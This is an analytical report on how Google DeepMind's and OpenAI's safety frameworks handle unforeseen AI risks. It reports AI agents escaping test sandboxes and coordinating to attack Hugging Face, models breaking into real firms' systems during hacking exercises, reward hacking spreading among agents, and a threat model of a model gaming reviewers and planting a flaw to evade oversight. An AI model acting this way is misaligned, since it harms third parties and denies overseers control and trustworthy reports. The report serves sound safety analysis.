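In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved in the 25 years since the prize was announced. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least a 50% chance and another quarter giving 10% or less.

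About fourteen months later, in November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem about the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

The 10% figure somewhat overstates the forecasters' error, because many who gave low numbers cited the rules of the prize, which require at least two years between publication and award. But others doubted the technology. Some thought that such problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that the current type of AI could not make, and one expert said it could only apply known techniques. Those doubts now look mistaken. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years,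 as saying that the AI proof introduces a completely new construction.

For the panel, this was again a surprise in timing, because its forecasts covered the capability and gave dates. By contrast, the threshold frameworks have no level for it. None of Google DeepMind's five critical capability levels or OpenAI's three tracked categories is about mathematics. This is sensible, since a proof about prime numbers is harmless, but it means a model can go from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis without reaching any level written for that ability. If the same inventiveness proved dangerous in another field without a level, the company's tests would give no warning, even if many experts had forecast the inventiveness.

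A framework can therefore miss a capability that people could have imagined, if the company left it off the list, perhaps because nobody had connected it to a serious harm. This makes the foresight problem somewhat easier to deal with, because a company could search existing forecasts for capabilities that its levels don't cover. But a good record of naming capabilities in advance, among forecasters at large, is weak evidence that any one company's list is complete.

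How good that record is depends on how broadly one describes a capability. People have predicted that AI will do almost everything humans can do, so no kind of capability could be a surprise when described that broadly. A company needs a much narrower description to design a test. "AI will make original discoveries" covers the 2026 proofs and would cover a new kind of weapon, but a tester couldn't use it to decide what to look for.

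## Unforeseen routes to harm and combinations of risks

Even a company that listed every dangerous capability could miss a route to severe harm, because it sets each level with particular harms in mind. A model below every level could still contribute to a disaster in four ways. Someone may find a new use for a capability the company has already tested. Several capabilities, each below its level, may combine to enable severe harm. Several agents (models that act on their own, for example by running code) may do together what none could do alone. Or the model may be given new tools, more users or work inside the company.

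### New uses for a known capability

In the earlier example, analysts worried about an attack on a water plant and set their threshold at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in industrial software. Suppose that many railway signals run on old software with flaws that the manufacturer published years ago and nobody fixed. A model well below the threshold may give a gang all the help it needs to crash trains using those flaws. Even if new routes to harm mostly depend on a few listed capabilities, the threshold covers a new route only if that route needs at least as much of the capability as the old one.

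Google had a minor incident of this kind in May 2026, a month after publishing version 3.1 of its framework. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Irregular had accidentally left internet access open. Gemini used basic techniques, such as guessing passwords, and stopped once it identified the companies as real.

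Guessing passwords takes far less skill than the cyber critical capability level (CCL) describes, so a test of hacking skill would not have predicted the break-ins. The framework may not have required such a test beforehand, because Google DeepMind can skip the capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its governance body accepts the risk. Irregular said it notified the AI companies concerned in late July, about two months after the break-ins.

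### Capabilities that add up

Suppose the railway attack takes three steps: deceiving an employee, breaking into the signalling software and working out which signals to change. Without AI, a gang has a 0.2 chance of succeeding at each step, and a model raises that to 0.5. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three rises from 0.2³ = 0.008 to 0.5³ = 0.125. The whole attack becomes about 16 times as likely to succeed, although each step becomes only 2.5 times as likely. A company that set its threshold at a fourfold improvement in any one step would therefore judge this model acceptable on all three.

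The steps may not be independent, however. Perhaps a fifth of gangs are skilled enough to succeed at every step and the rest fail at every step. If the model raises the share of capable gangs to half, the whole attack becomes only 2.5 times as likely. Dependence can also make the increase larger, because a model that keeps track of the whole plan might ensure that any gang that gets through the first step also gets through the others.

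| How the steps are related | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with or without the model | 0.8% | 12.5% | 15.6-fold |
| The same gangs succeed at every step, with or without the model | 20% | 50% | 2.5-fold |
| Independent without the model, but with it the same gangs succeed at every step | 0.8% | 50% | 62.5-fold |

The risk can also remain small after a large increase. Suppose the attack has a fourth step that the model can't help with and that only 1% of gangs manage. The increase in the first row is still 15.6-fold, but the chance of a successful attack is about 0.1%.

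Google DeepMind's framework can deal with this problem within a single domain. It defines its CBRN and cyber levels by the expected harm a model adds, so testers who run a whole attack would see the 16-fold increase. The railway attack is harder to catch because it combines manipulation, hacking and railway engineering. The framework has separate levels for manipulation and cyber, and none for engineering. Google DeepMind says its risk assessments will involve general abilities such as reasoning and tool use, but it sets no level for a combination of domains.

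Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of risk. They make 91 pairs, 364 groups of three and 16,369 groups of two or more. Experts could probably dismiss most of the pairs after some thought, but each remaining pair would need its own scenario and test. Testing complete attacks, which use whatever combination of capabilities they need, takes less work, but a company can do this only for attacks that somebody has thought of.

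### Agents that interact

Companies mostly test one agent at a time, but Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many safety properties of single agents do not carry over to groups. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used Claude to split harmful work into harmless-looking tasks, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the harmful work when it was split up this way.

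Agents can also change each other's behaviour without any human attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, but 94% did so after seeing in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

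Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted a cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When some of the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, overall cheating after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the effect did not appear in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But according to the technology site tbreak, when Google DeepMind researchers set 100 Gemini agents to work on mathematical conjectures, one found a hole in the proof checker. Fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes, although some agents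 audited the fakes and complained.

Cheating on a programming test is not a severe harm, so Vaid's results should not trigger any level in Google DeepMind's framework. But the framework could also miss a more dangerous change of the same kind. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, but Vaid's agents had gained no capability. The framework considers a model's tendency to misbehave only when assessing the residual risk of a model that has reached a level. If the company measured that tendency on single agents, it would use the 7% figure and miss the 94%.

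### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the main model involved was a research model for internal use only. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they left messages for each other in a shared software service.

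About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

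Working together does not always make agents more capable. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many software flaws as single agents that processed the same total amount of text. But Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where working in parallel lets attackers do more before defenders respond.

If OpenAI had been using Google DeepMind's framework, the most relevant trigger would have been the tracked capability level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google DeepMind would then periodically assess the risk from the model, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and could require monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Such monitoring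 might have worked, since OpenAI says its current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

But the trigger would probably have come too late. Google DeepMind requires a capability assessment before a model's first external release, and OpenAI did not intend to release this model. Google DeepMind also applies its process during development "as appropriate", so it might have assessed the model earlier. But to accept the risk of a model at this level, it requires deployment mitigations only for external release and high-risk internal use, and explicitly not for further development. Tests of an unreleased research model could easily count as further development.

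OpenAI's own framework had a similar gap. It requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its Critical level, and OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale that also took part in the incident, at the lower High level. The first model OpenAI placed at Critical for cyber was Astra, which was not involved. OpenAI did not determine until 7 August, after the attack, that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

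People noticed the problem long before any capability trigger would have detected it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were, and OpenAI restarted the tests after fixing the faults it had found.

### When the setting changes

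A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. Suppose one user in ten million would attempt a serious attack, and a model gives each attempt a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.001 with a million users and 1 with a billion.

Google DeepMind considers the scale of a release when it assesses residual risk, but it requires that assessment only for models that have reached a capability level. Since it defines several levels by added expected harm, it could also consider the number of users when deciding whether a model has reached one. But its framework does not require a new assessment when that number grows.

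New tools can have a similar effect. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of instructions, then compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. Google DeepMind can anticipate such systems through its tests with supporting software only if that software is about as good as what attackers later build.

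A change of setting can be as small as one sentence. Vaid told some agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone that were told this, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not told this and had no teammates' work to look at.

The four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 also involved an unexpected setting. In each one, a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected. Anthropic found that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its released models. The safeguards on one released model, Claude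 Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. A model that skilled might well have reached Google DeepMind's cyber CCL, but this would have changed little, because the required deployment mitigations apply only to external release and the security measures mainly protect the weights. Neither would necessarily have kept a model off the internet during testing.

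Some of this danger is hard to avoid because evaluators remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. A model may therefore be in its riskiest setting before the company knows which capability levels it has reached. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test in July. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters.

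### Were these risks missing from the lists?

All of these incidents involve cyber attack or misalignment, domains that companies had already listed. Anthropic considers its incidents more severe than the misbehaviour it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment. Of the incidents with several agents, Anderson writes that "None of this was unanticipated", and cites 2025 research that warned of dangerous capabilities in groups of agents. On this view, companies need better scenarios and earlier checks, but not longer lists of domains.

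That is largely right for these incidents. Because Anthropic already tested its models for cyber risks and misalignment, it could quickly add a misconfigured hacking exercise to its tests. OpenAI could extend an existing monitoring system. A company would find it much harder to respond to a danger for which it had no tests, experts or monitoring.

Companies build their tests from scenarios, so they can miss a danger even in a listed domain if they fail to foresee the relevant scenario. For example, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It says its testing did not anticipate the incidents, and that other gaps probably remain.

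Knowing about a danger in general also did not help people foresee its form. Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had started several others. Cotra was surprised by how many agents were involved, how much they communicated and how willing they were to risk their own tasks for the group (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

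The known incidents are also a biased sample. Companies give models hacking tasks with safeguards removed, so accidents are especially likely to involve hacking. Anthropic searched more widely, scanning about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to cyber security. It found no other cases of similar or worse severity. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed dangers that don't involve it.

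## Google DeepMind's exploratory and tracked capability levels

A company may suspect a danger before it can test for it. For example, an analyst may worry about attacks on railway signals but not yet be able to say which capabilities an attacker would need. Waiting for a full threat model would leave the danger off the company's list in the meantime, but setting a binding threshold straight away could delay a release because of a badly drawn definition. Google DeepMind's solution is to publish a level but call it exploratory, which means that the research behind it is immature and the company may change it substantially.

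An exploratory level falls between an unlisted risk, for which the company has written nothing down, and a binding threshold, which determines what the company must do before a release. The company has defined the capability that worries it, but whether it must act when a model reaches the level depends on the rules it has attached. Google DeepMind has attached very different rules to levels with the same label.

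In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), which sit below its critical capability levels (CCLs). Unlike the exploratory levels, TCLs are binding. Google DeepMind replaced its exploratory levels for misalignment with one TCL.

| Level | Rule for accepting the risk | Safety case | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning 1 and 2 (exploratory, until April 2026) | None | Not required | None |
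| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory, since September 2025) | Same as for CBRN and cyber CCLs | Required | 2, raised to 2+ in April 2026 |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked, since April 2026) | Covers external release and high-risk internal use | Not required | None |
| CBRN uplift (tracked, since April 2026) | Covers external release | Not required | None |

### Misalignment

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, had no level for misalignment. The second, from February 2025, added two levels for instrumental reasoning, which means working out the steps towards a goal, and version 3.0, from September 2025, kept both. A model reached Level 1 if, without further mitigations, the company could not "rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reached Level 2 if the company could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs,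 including its written reasoning. Today's TCL for stealth and situational awareness has almost the same wording as Level 1.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind described these levels as "intended for illustration only" and gave no criteria for accepting the risk from a model that reached them. It also left misalignment off its list of domains where severe harm was most likely. For Level 1 it suggested an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning, which it "may" apply to high-stakes uses inside the company, and for Level 2 it proposed only future research.

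This left a gap in the acceptance rules. Version 3.0 allowed Google DeepMind to release models that had not reached any CCL. The instrumental reasoning levels were called CCLs, so a model at Level 1 did not qualify, but no other rule covered it. The company could have released the model, monitored it or held it back without breaking any commitment on misalignment.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind replaced these levels with the tracked capability level (TCL), which kept the Level 1 definition but added obligations. Besides carrying out periodic risk assessments, Google DeepMind must now add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them. An internal governance body must also accept the residual risk before an external release or a high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research.

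The governance body can accept the risk if mitigations have reduced it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second condition can be enough even without extra mitigations. But a model reaches the level partly by being able to get around basic oversight, which makes evidence of its good behaviour harder to trust.

Google DeepMind also lowered its rating of the harm from misaligned agents. In version 3.0 it discussed them as a risk of severe harm, whereas a TCL is for harm that is significant but not severe. The company now says that misalignment risks may begin at the tracked level and may become severe at the CCLs for ML R&D. Since the definition of the tracked level barely changed, the lower rating reflects a different judgement about how much harm such a model could do. The lower rating is also why the company needs no safety case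 for a model at this level.

The old Level 2 has no direct successor. A model that can hide its plans from a monitor reading its reasoning, but is too poor a researcher to speed up AI progress, would have reached Level 2 under version 3.0. Under version 3.1, it is at the same TCL as a model that can get around only basic oversight. Google DeepMind may notice the difference when it assesses how well its defences work, but no higher level requires it to do more. The company's list of changes mentions merging misalignment and ML R&D into one domain, but not dropping Level 2, for which the company had no mitigation ready.

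The tracked level is broader than most capability levels. It depends on whether a model could escape control, not on foreseeing what a misaligned model would do, so it covers many harms that nobody has described. Its main weakness, as in the Hugging Face case, is that it does not require deployment mitigations during development.

### Harmful manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind first set a capability level for harmful manipulation, the ability to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It called the level exploratory because research into manipulation as a severe risk was at an early stage.

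Unlike the misalignment levels, however, this one was subject from the start to the same acceptance rules as the CBRN and cyber levels, including the need for an approved safety case before release. The exploratory label here meant that Google DeepMind might redefine the level later, but the company still had to follow the rules in the meantime.

Version 3.1 keeps the same definition and label. The recommended security level rose from 2 to 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the increase covered three types of capability, so it was not specific to manipulation.

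Google DeepMind has not set a tracked capability level (TCL) for manipulation, though it says it may add TCLs for other risks as its threat modelling develops. A model that could cause significant but not severe harm through manipulation therefore reaches no level. If a model could cause a similar amount of harm through CBRN weapons, it would reach a TCL and get a residual risk assessment.

Version 3.1 of the framework seems to be the latest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses the model against both the critical capability level and the tracked capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a distinction that did not exist before April. If version 3.1 is the latest, the manipulation level has been exploratory for more than fourteen months. The framework sets no date by which the company must confirm, change or withdraw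 the level.

### What else changed in version 3.1

Adding TCLs narrowed Google DeepMind's rule for accepting models without further assessment. Version 3.0 only required a model to be below every CCL. Now the model must also be below every TCL, so the company has to assess the residual risk from some models that it could previously have released without that assessment.

Version 3.1 also requires approval for "high-risk" internal deployments of models at an ML R&D level, whereas version 3.0 required it for "large scale" ones. A small team that gives such a model control over security systems now needs approval, but a large and harmless internal deployment may not.

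Version 3.1 also loosened the rule for reassessing updated models. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind reassessed an updated model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 requires this only if the company also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This saves work when an update is harmless. But those reasons concern the listed risks, so a new capability that matters only for an unlisted risk may not lead to a new assessment.

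### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI once addressed unlisted risks more directly. One of the five elements of its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was "Seeking out unknown-unknowns", the search for new kinds of catastrophic risk that Collman and colleagues thought would start too late. OpenAI admitted that its list of four tracked categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

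OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of watching for new risks and arguing for adding them to the framework, with draft wording and the evidence for and against. The team had to report every month to OpenAI's leadership, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group. The leadership would then decide whether to add the proposed category, and the board could overrule that decision.

The unknown unknowns element probably had little content. OpenAI defined levels from Low to Critical for each of its four tracked categories and sketched some tests. It did neither for unknown unknowns, though it gave them a row in a sample scorecard, with a score of Low both before and after mitigations. It is hard to see how that score could have changed. Finding nothing would give the team no grounds to raise it, and any risk the team did find would no longer be unknown and would need its own category.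 OpenAI's rule against releasing any model with a score above Medium could therefore never have applied to this row.

OpenAI also said little about how the team should search. It mentioned following research and monitoring misuse, but misuse becomes visible only once people have access to the model.

The second version of the framework, from April 2025, has no such element, and the removal is not among the twelve key changes OpenAI listed. OpenAI now believed that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. This is consistent with the earlier admission, since a limited number can still be larger than the number on the list. OpenAI still promised to review its tracked categories periodically and when it learned something significant, but it no longer gave any team the job of looking for risks that nobody had identified.

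### Entry criteria and Research Categories

In the same version, OpenAI set five criteria that a risk has to meet before the company tracks it:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
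- **Net new:** people could not cause the harm in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent or repair it.

A threshold has to be measurable, so the list depends on what tests exist. A newly suspected danger is especially likely to fail this criterion, however serious it is, because nobody has had time to build a test for it.

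OpenAI's Research Categories are meant for risks that fail one or more of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI works on threat models and tests for these risks and commits to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and decides whether the evidence justifies changing the framework. These commitments are more specific than anything OpenAI had previously promised about unknown unknowns.

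A Research Category does not stop a release by itself. For long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, OpenAI proposes to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, but only if the model also reaches a High or Critical level in a tracked category. If a model can survive and replicate on its own, OpenAI proposes to turn that Research Category into a tracked one, but it has not yet decided what the safeguards would then be.

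Three of the five Research Categories had also been moved down from tracked status. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication had been part of a tracked category called model autonomy, and nuclear and radiological weapons had been tracked alongside biological and chemical ones. The other two, deliberate underperformance on tests and undermining safeguards, had no category of their own in 2023.

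The nuclear case shows a problem with the measurability criterion. OpenAI explained that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, scarce materials and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Those obstacles are a good reason to expect little help from a model, but the limits on study also make it hard for OpenAI to confirm that the help is small.

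### Persuasion at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion too. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category and did not make persuasion a Research Category. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It left persuasion to its usage rules, its model behavior specification and its misuse investigations.

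Five months later, Google DeepMind added its manipulation level. The two companies don't seem to have disagreed much about the facts. Google DeepMind also thinks harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, but it uses this to argue against very costly security measures. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, a slow and repairable harm does not qualify for tracking. Whether a company sets a level for a danger therefore depends partly on what it thinks levels are for.

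OpenAI has since brought manipulation back into its policies in a weaker form. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a category but calls the approach exploratory. It says "this risk tier" may change substantially, although it defines no tier for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand. The framework defines three tiers for loss of control, but calls most of that scale exploratory too.

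When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was still using the framework's tracked categories in November, despite the revision it had promised in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, arranges safeguards by stage, from isolating models during research to preventing misuse after release. Such isolation can help against unlisted risks, but it does not identify them.

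### Did the removal matter?

Losing the scorecard row probably did no harm. Losing the duty to search is more serious, because a team that must report every month has to keep looking, and senior people have to hear what it finds. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI called "paranoia" a guiding principle of the team's work. He warned that careful testing of the things that are natural to check can still miss something important. A Research Category does not address this concern, because OpenAI can create one only after somebody has named the risk.

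It is harder to say how much the search achieved while it lasted. The two new categories in 2025 may have come from it, but OpenAI does not say so in its framework. AI safety researchers were already worried about both, so the company could have found them by reading other people's work.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Even if the team remains, the current framework does not require it to look for unknown risks.

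### From a suspicion to a rule

Google DeepMind's misalignment levels are the best evidence that a provisional stage can help. In the roughly fourteen months between the first instrumental reasoning levels and the binding TCL, the company kept the core definition while its researchers worked on tests, such as those in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. By April 2026 it could attach obligations to a definition it already had. It might have moved just as fast without publishing the early levels, but publishing them allowed outsiders to criticise the definition and to see that Level 2 has been removed.

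The manipulation level shows that a company can also attach obligations while the research is still immature. This is the better approach, because a level "for illustration only" protects nobody if a model reaches it early. The company may sometimes apply safeguards because of a poor definition, but it could limit this problem by setting a date for reviewing each exploratory level. A review date would also make it harder to leave a difficult risk in the provisional stage indefinitely.

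None of this helps with a danger that nobody suspects. Google DeepMind introduced its manipulation level 21 months after OpenAI published detailed levels for persuasion, so the danger was already well known. In the railway example, an exploratory level would let the company act on the analyst's worry much sooner, but only because the analyst had thought of railways.

Google DeepMind has committed to keep looking for further domains but has set no schedule for doing so. Its framework doesn't name a team to carry out the search, whereas OpenAI's 2023 framework named one.

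## Threat-model research at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind promises to keep looking for further risk domains during risk identification, the first stage of its process. It draws on internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside research, and considers what its models can do, how they tend to behave, and what tools and access they have. If it concludes that another domain could produce significant or severe risks, it will update its approach "as appropriate".

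Google DeepMind doesn't say what method it uses for this search or how much evidence it would need to add a domain. It can add domains when it reviews the framework each year, and it will hold a review sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate.

The company also does not promise to publish what it finds. Its governance bodies see the assessment behind each review, and its stated aim of informing governments applies only to models that have reached a critical capability level (CCL). If its researchers considered attacks on railway signals and decided not to add a domain for them, outsiders might never learn of the decision or the reasons. The company says it tries to learn from incidents after release, but it mentions only incidents in its existing domains.

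### Four areas of risk

The company's published research explains more fully how it thinks about risks that have no predefined capability level. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use the example of an AI system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group risks by the cause of the harm, because risks with similar causes tend to need similar mitigations.

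| Area | Cause of the harm | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately does harm with the model | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with the model's help | Covered |
| Misalignment | The model knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | The model gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Covered |
| Mistakes | The model does harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid burns out a line that needed maintenance | Set aside |
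| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | People gradually lose control as AI takes over political and economic decisions | Set aside |

Shah and colleagues say that these areas overlap and don't cover everything. They expect that a danger spanning two areas will mostly need the mitigations for both, and leave mitigations for particular combinations to future work.

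Grouping risks by cause makes the approach to misalignment less dependent on foresight. For example, the company can treat a model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring its actions, without knowing what harm it might try to do. The approach to misuse depends much more on foresight, because it starts by identifying dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues expect it to work for future capabilities too, provided that threat modelling identifies each risk before it leads to severe harm, a condition that the foresight problem calls into question.

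Google DeepMind researchers do not focus on mistakes because standard safety engineering, such as testing, has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. Gemini's break-ins at three companies in May 2026 fit the mistakes category best, since the model stopped once it identified the companies as real, and the harm was minor.

But Shah and colleagues name military use and scientific research as settings where mistakes could plausibly do severe harm. A model doing research might invent a dangerous technology without realising the danger. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. They suggest that if scientists had not already warned about it, an AI system might have developed it without understanding the risks.

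This case is hard for a threshold framework because neither the company nor the model knows about the danger. Much of the company's approach to misalignment relies on overseers learning everything the model knows, which would not help here. The CBRN level might not help either, because it measures how much a model helps actors in scenarios the company has already written. The AI proofs of 2026 make this kind of accidental discovery easier to imagine than it was when the paper appeared in April 2025.

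Structural risks are out of scope because each tends to need its own solution, often including new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. That is a good reason for a company not to promise to solve them, but a weaker reason not to track them. Google DeepMind mentions structural risks in its current framework only as something that advanced ML R&D capabilities could make worse.

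### Risks left for later

For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and fixing what goes wrong. They accept that this approach is inadequate for severe harm. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. However, precautions based on little evidence may be useless or even harmful. Google DeepMind therefore works now on risks from capabilities it can foresee, and defers more speculative risks until it has better evidence.

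One deferred risk is goal drift. A model that reasoned powerfully enough while in use might revise its basic concepts, and its goals might change as a result. Its training would then no longer be a reliable guide to its behaviour. Shah and colleagues judged that the models of early 2025 were far from this, partly because those models were poor at learning new skills from what they encountered in use. They recommend monitoring this ability so that the company notices when the risk becomes more plausible. No level in version 3.1 of the framework measures this ability, although the company may track it in other ways.

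They also leave superintelligence for later work, and they expect it would have dangerous capabilities that they have not considered. The company can't monitor a particular ability as a warning sign of these, because nobody knows which abilities matter.

Deferring a risk is safe only if the company gets enough warning before the risk arrives. Shah and colleagues therefore assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that AI's general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They concede that if developers went in a single step from chatbots to AI that could replace all human work, people would very likely fail to foresee some major problem. With gradual progress, they expect to foresee the deferred risks in time to develop mitigations.

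If capabilities grow gradually, a small version of a danger will often appear before a catastrophic one, and a company that tests each new model will have several chances to notice it. This is a serious answer to the foresight problem, but a particular skill can appear suddenly even while general capability grows gradually, as Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022. Even if the skill also grows gradually, the company will foresee the danger only if someone measures the skill or recognises an early incident as a warning.

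Approximate continuity also doesn't imply any particular rate of progress in calendar time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if AI automates AI research, new capabilities could arrive before researchers have developed mitigations for them. They propose using AI to speed up safety research as well. They expect capabilities and safety research to accelerate at roughly similar rates in the foreseeable future, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets.

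That may be true of research on known problems. But a company can't run experiments on a danger until somebody suspects it exists, and faster coding may do little to speed up that step. This is a current concern because METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled.

### From a threat model to a safety argument

Once researchers have a threat model, they still have to use it to gather evidence about a particular AI model. Shah and colleagues describe several difficulties, starting with defining the threshold. A company might set the threshold at helping an amateur build a biological weapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to do severe harm. Before anyone can write a test, the company has to decide what counts as meaningful and which weapons to include, which Shah and colleagues say takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling".

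The test then has to stand in for an act that nobody can safely carry out. Because researchers can't let an amateur build a weapon, they can instead check whether a model helps the amateur answer multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. The result is useful only if success on the questions correlates closely with success in the laboratory.

Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as a determined attacker could make it perform. Shah and colleagues consider it an open question how much effort testers should put into this, because there is always another way to improve a model's performance.

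A low score supports an inability safety case if the tests track the real capability and the testers have tried hard enough. An inability safety case is an argument that the model could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it. For misalignment, the argument is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried.

A misalignment threat model shows how such an argument can go wrong. Shah and colleagues imagine developers who reward a model for how many of its code changes go into use. The model learns to aim for that number instead of good code, and takes shortcuts when its reviewers are unlikely to notice. The developers come to trust it and give it more permissions and less oversight. It then introduces a security flaw that lets it put code into use without review.

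In their analysis, a model becomes deceptive in this way when three things come together:

- **Flawed rewards:** training rewards behaviour that the developers did not want, which they consider very common.
- **Planning:** the model can make plans while in use, which they consider very likely as capabilities increase.
- **A long-term goal:** the model learns an unwanted goal that extends far beyond its current task. They are least certain about this, and put it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

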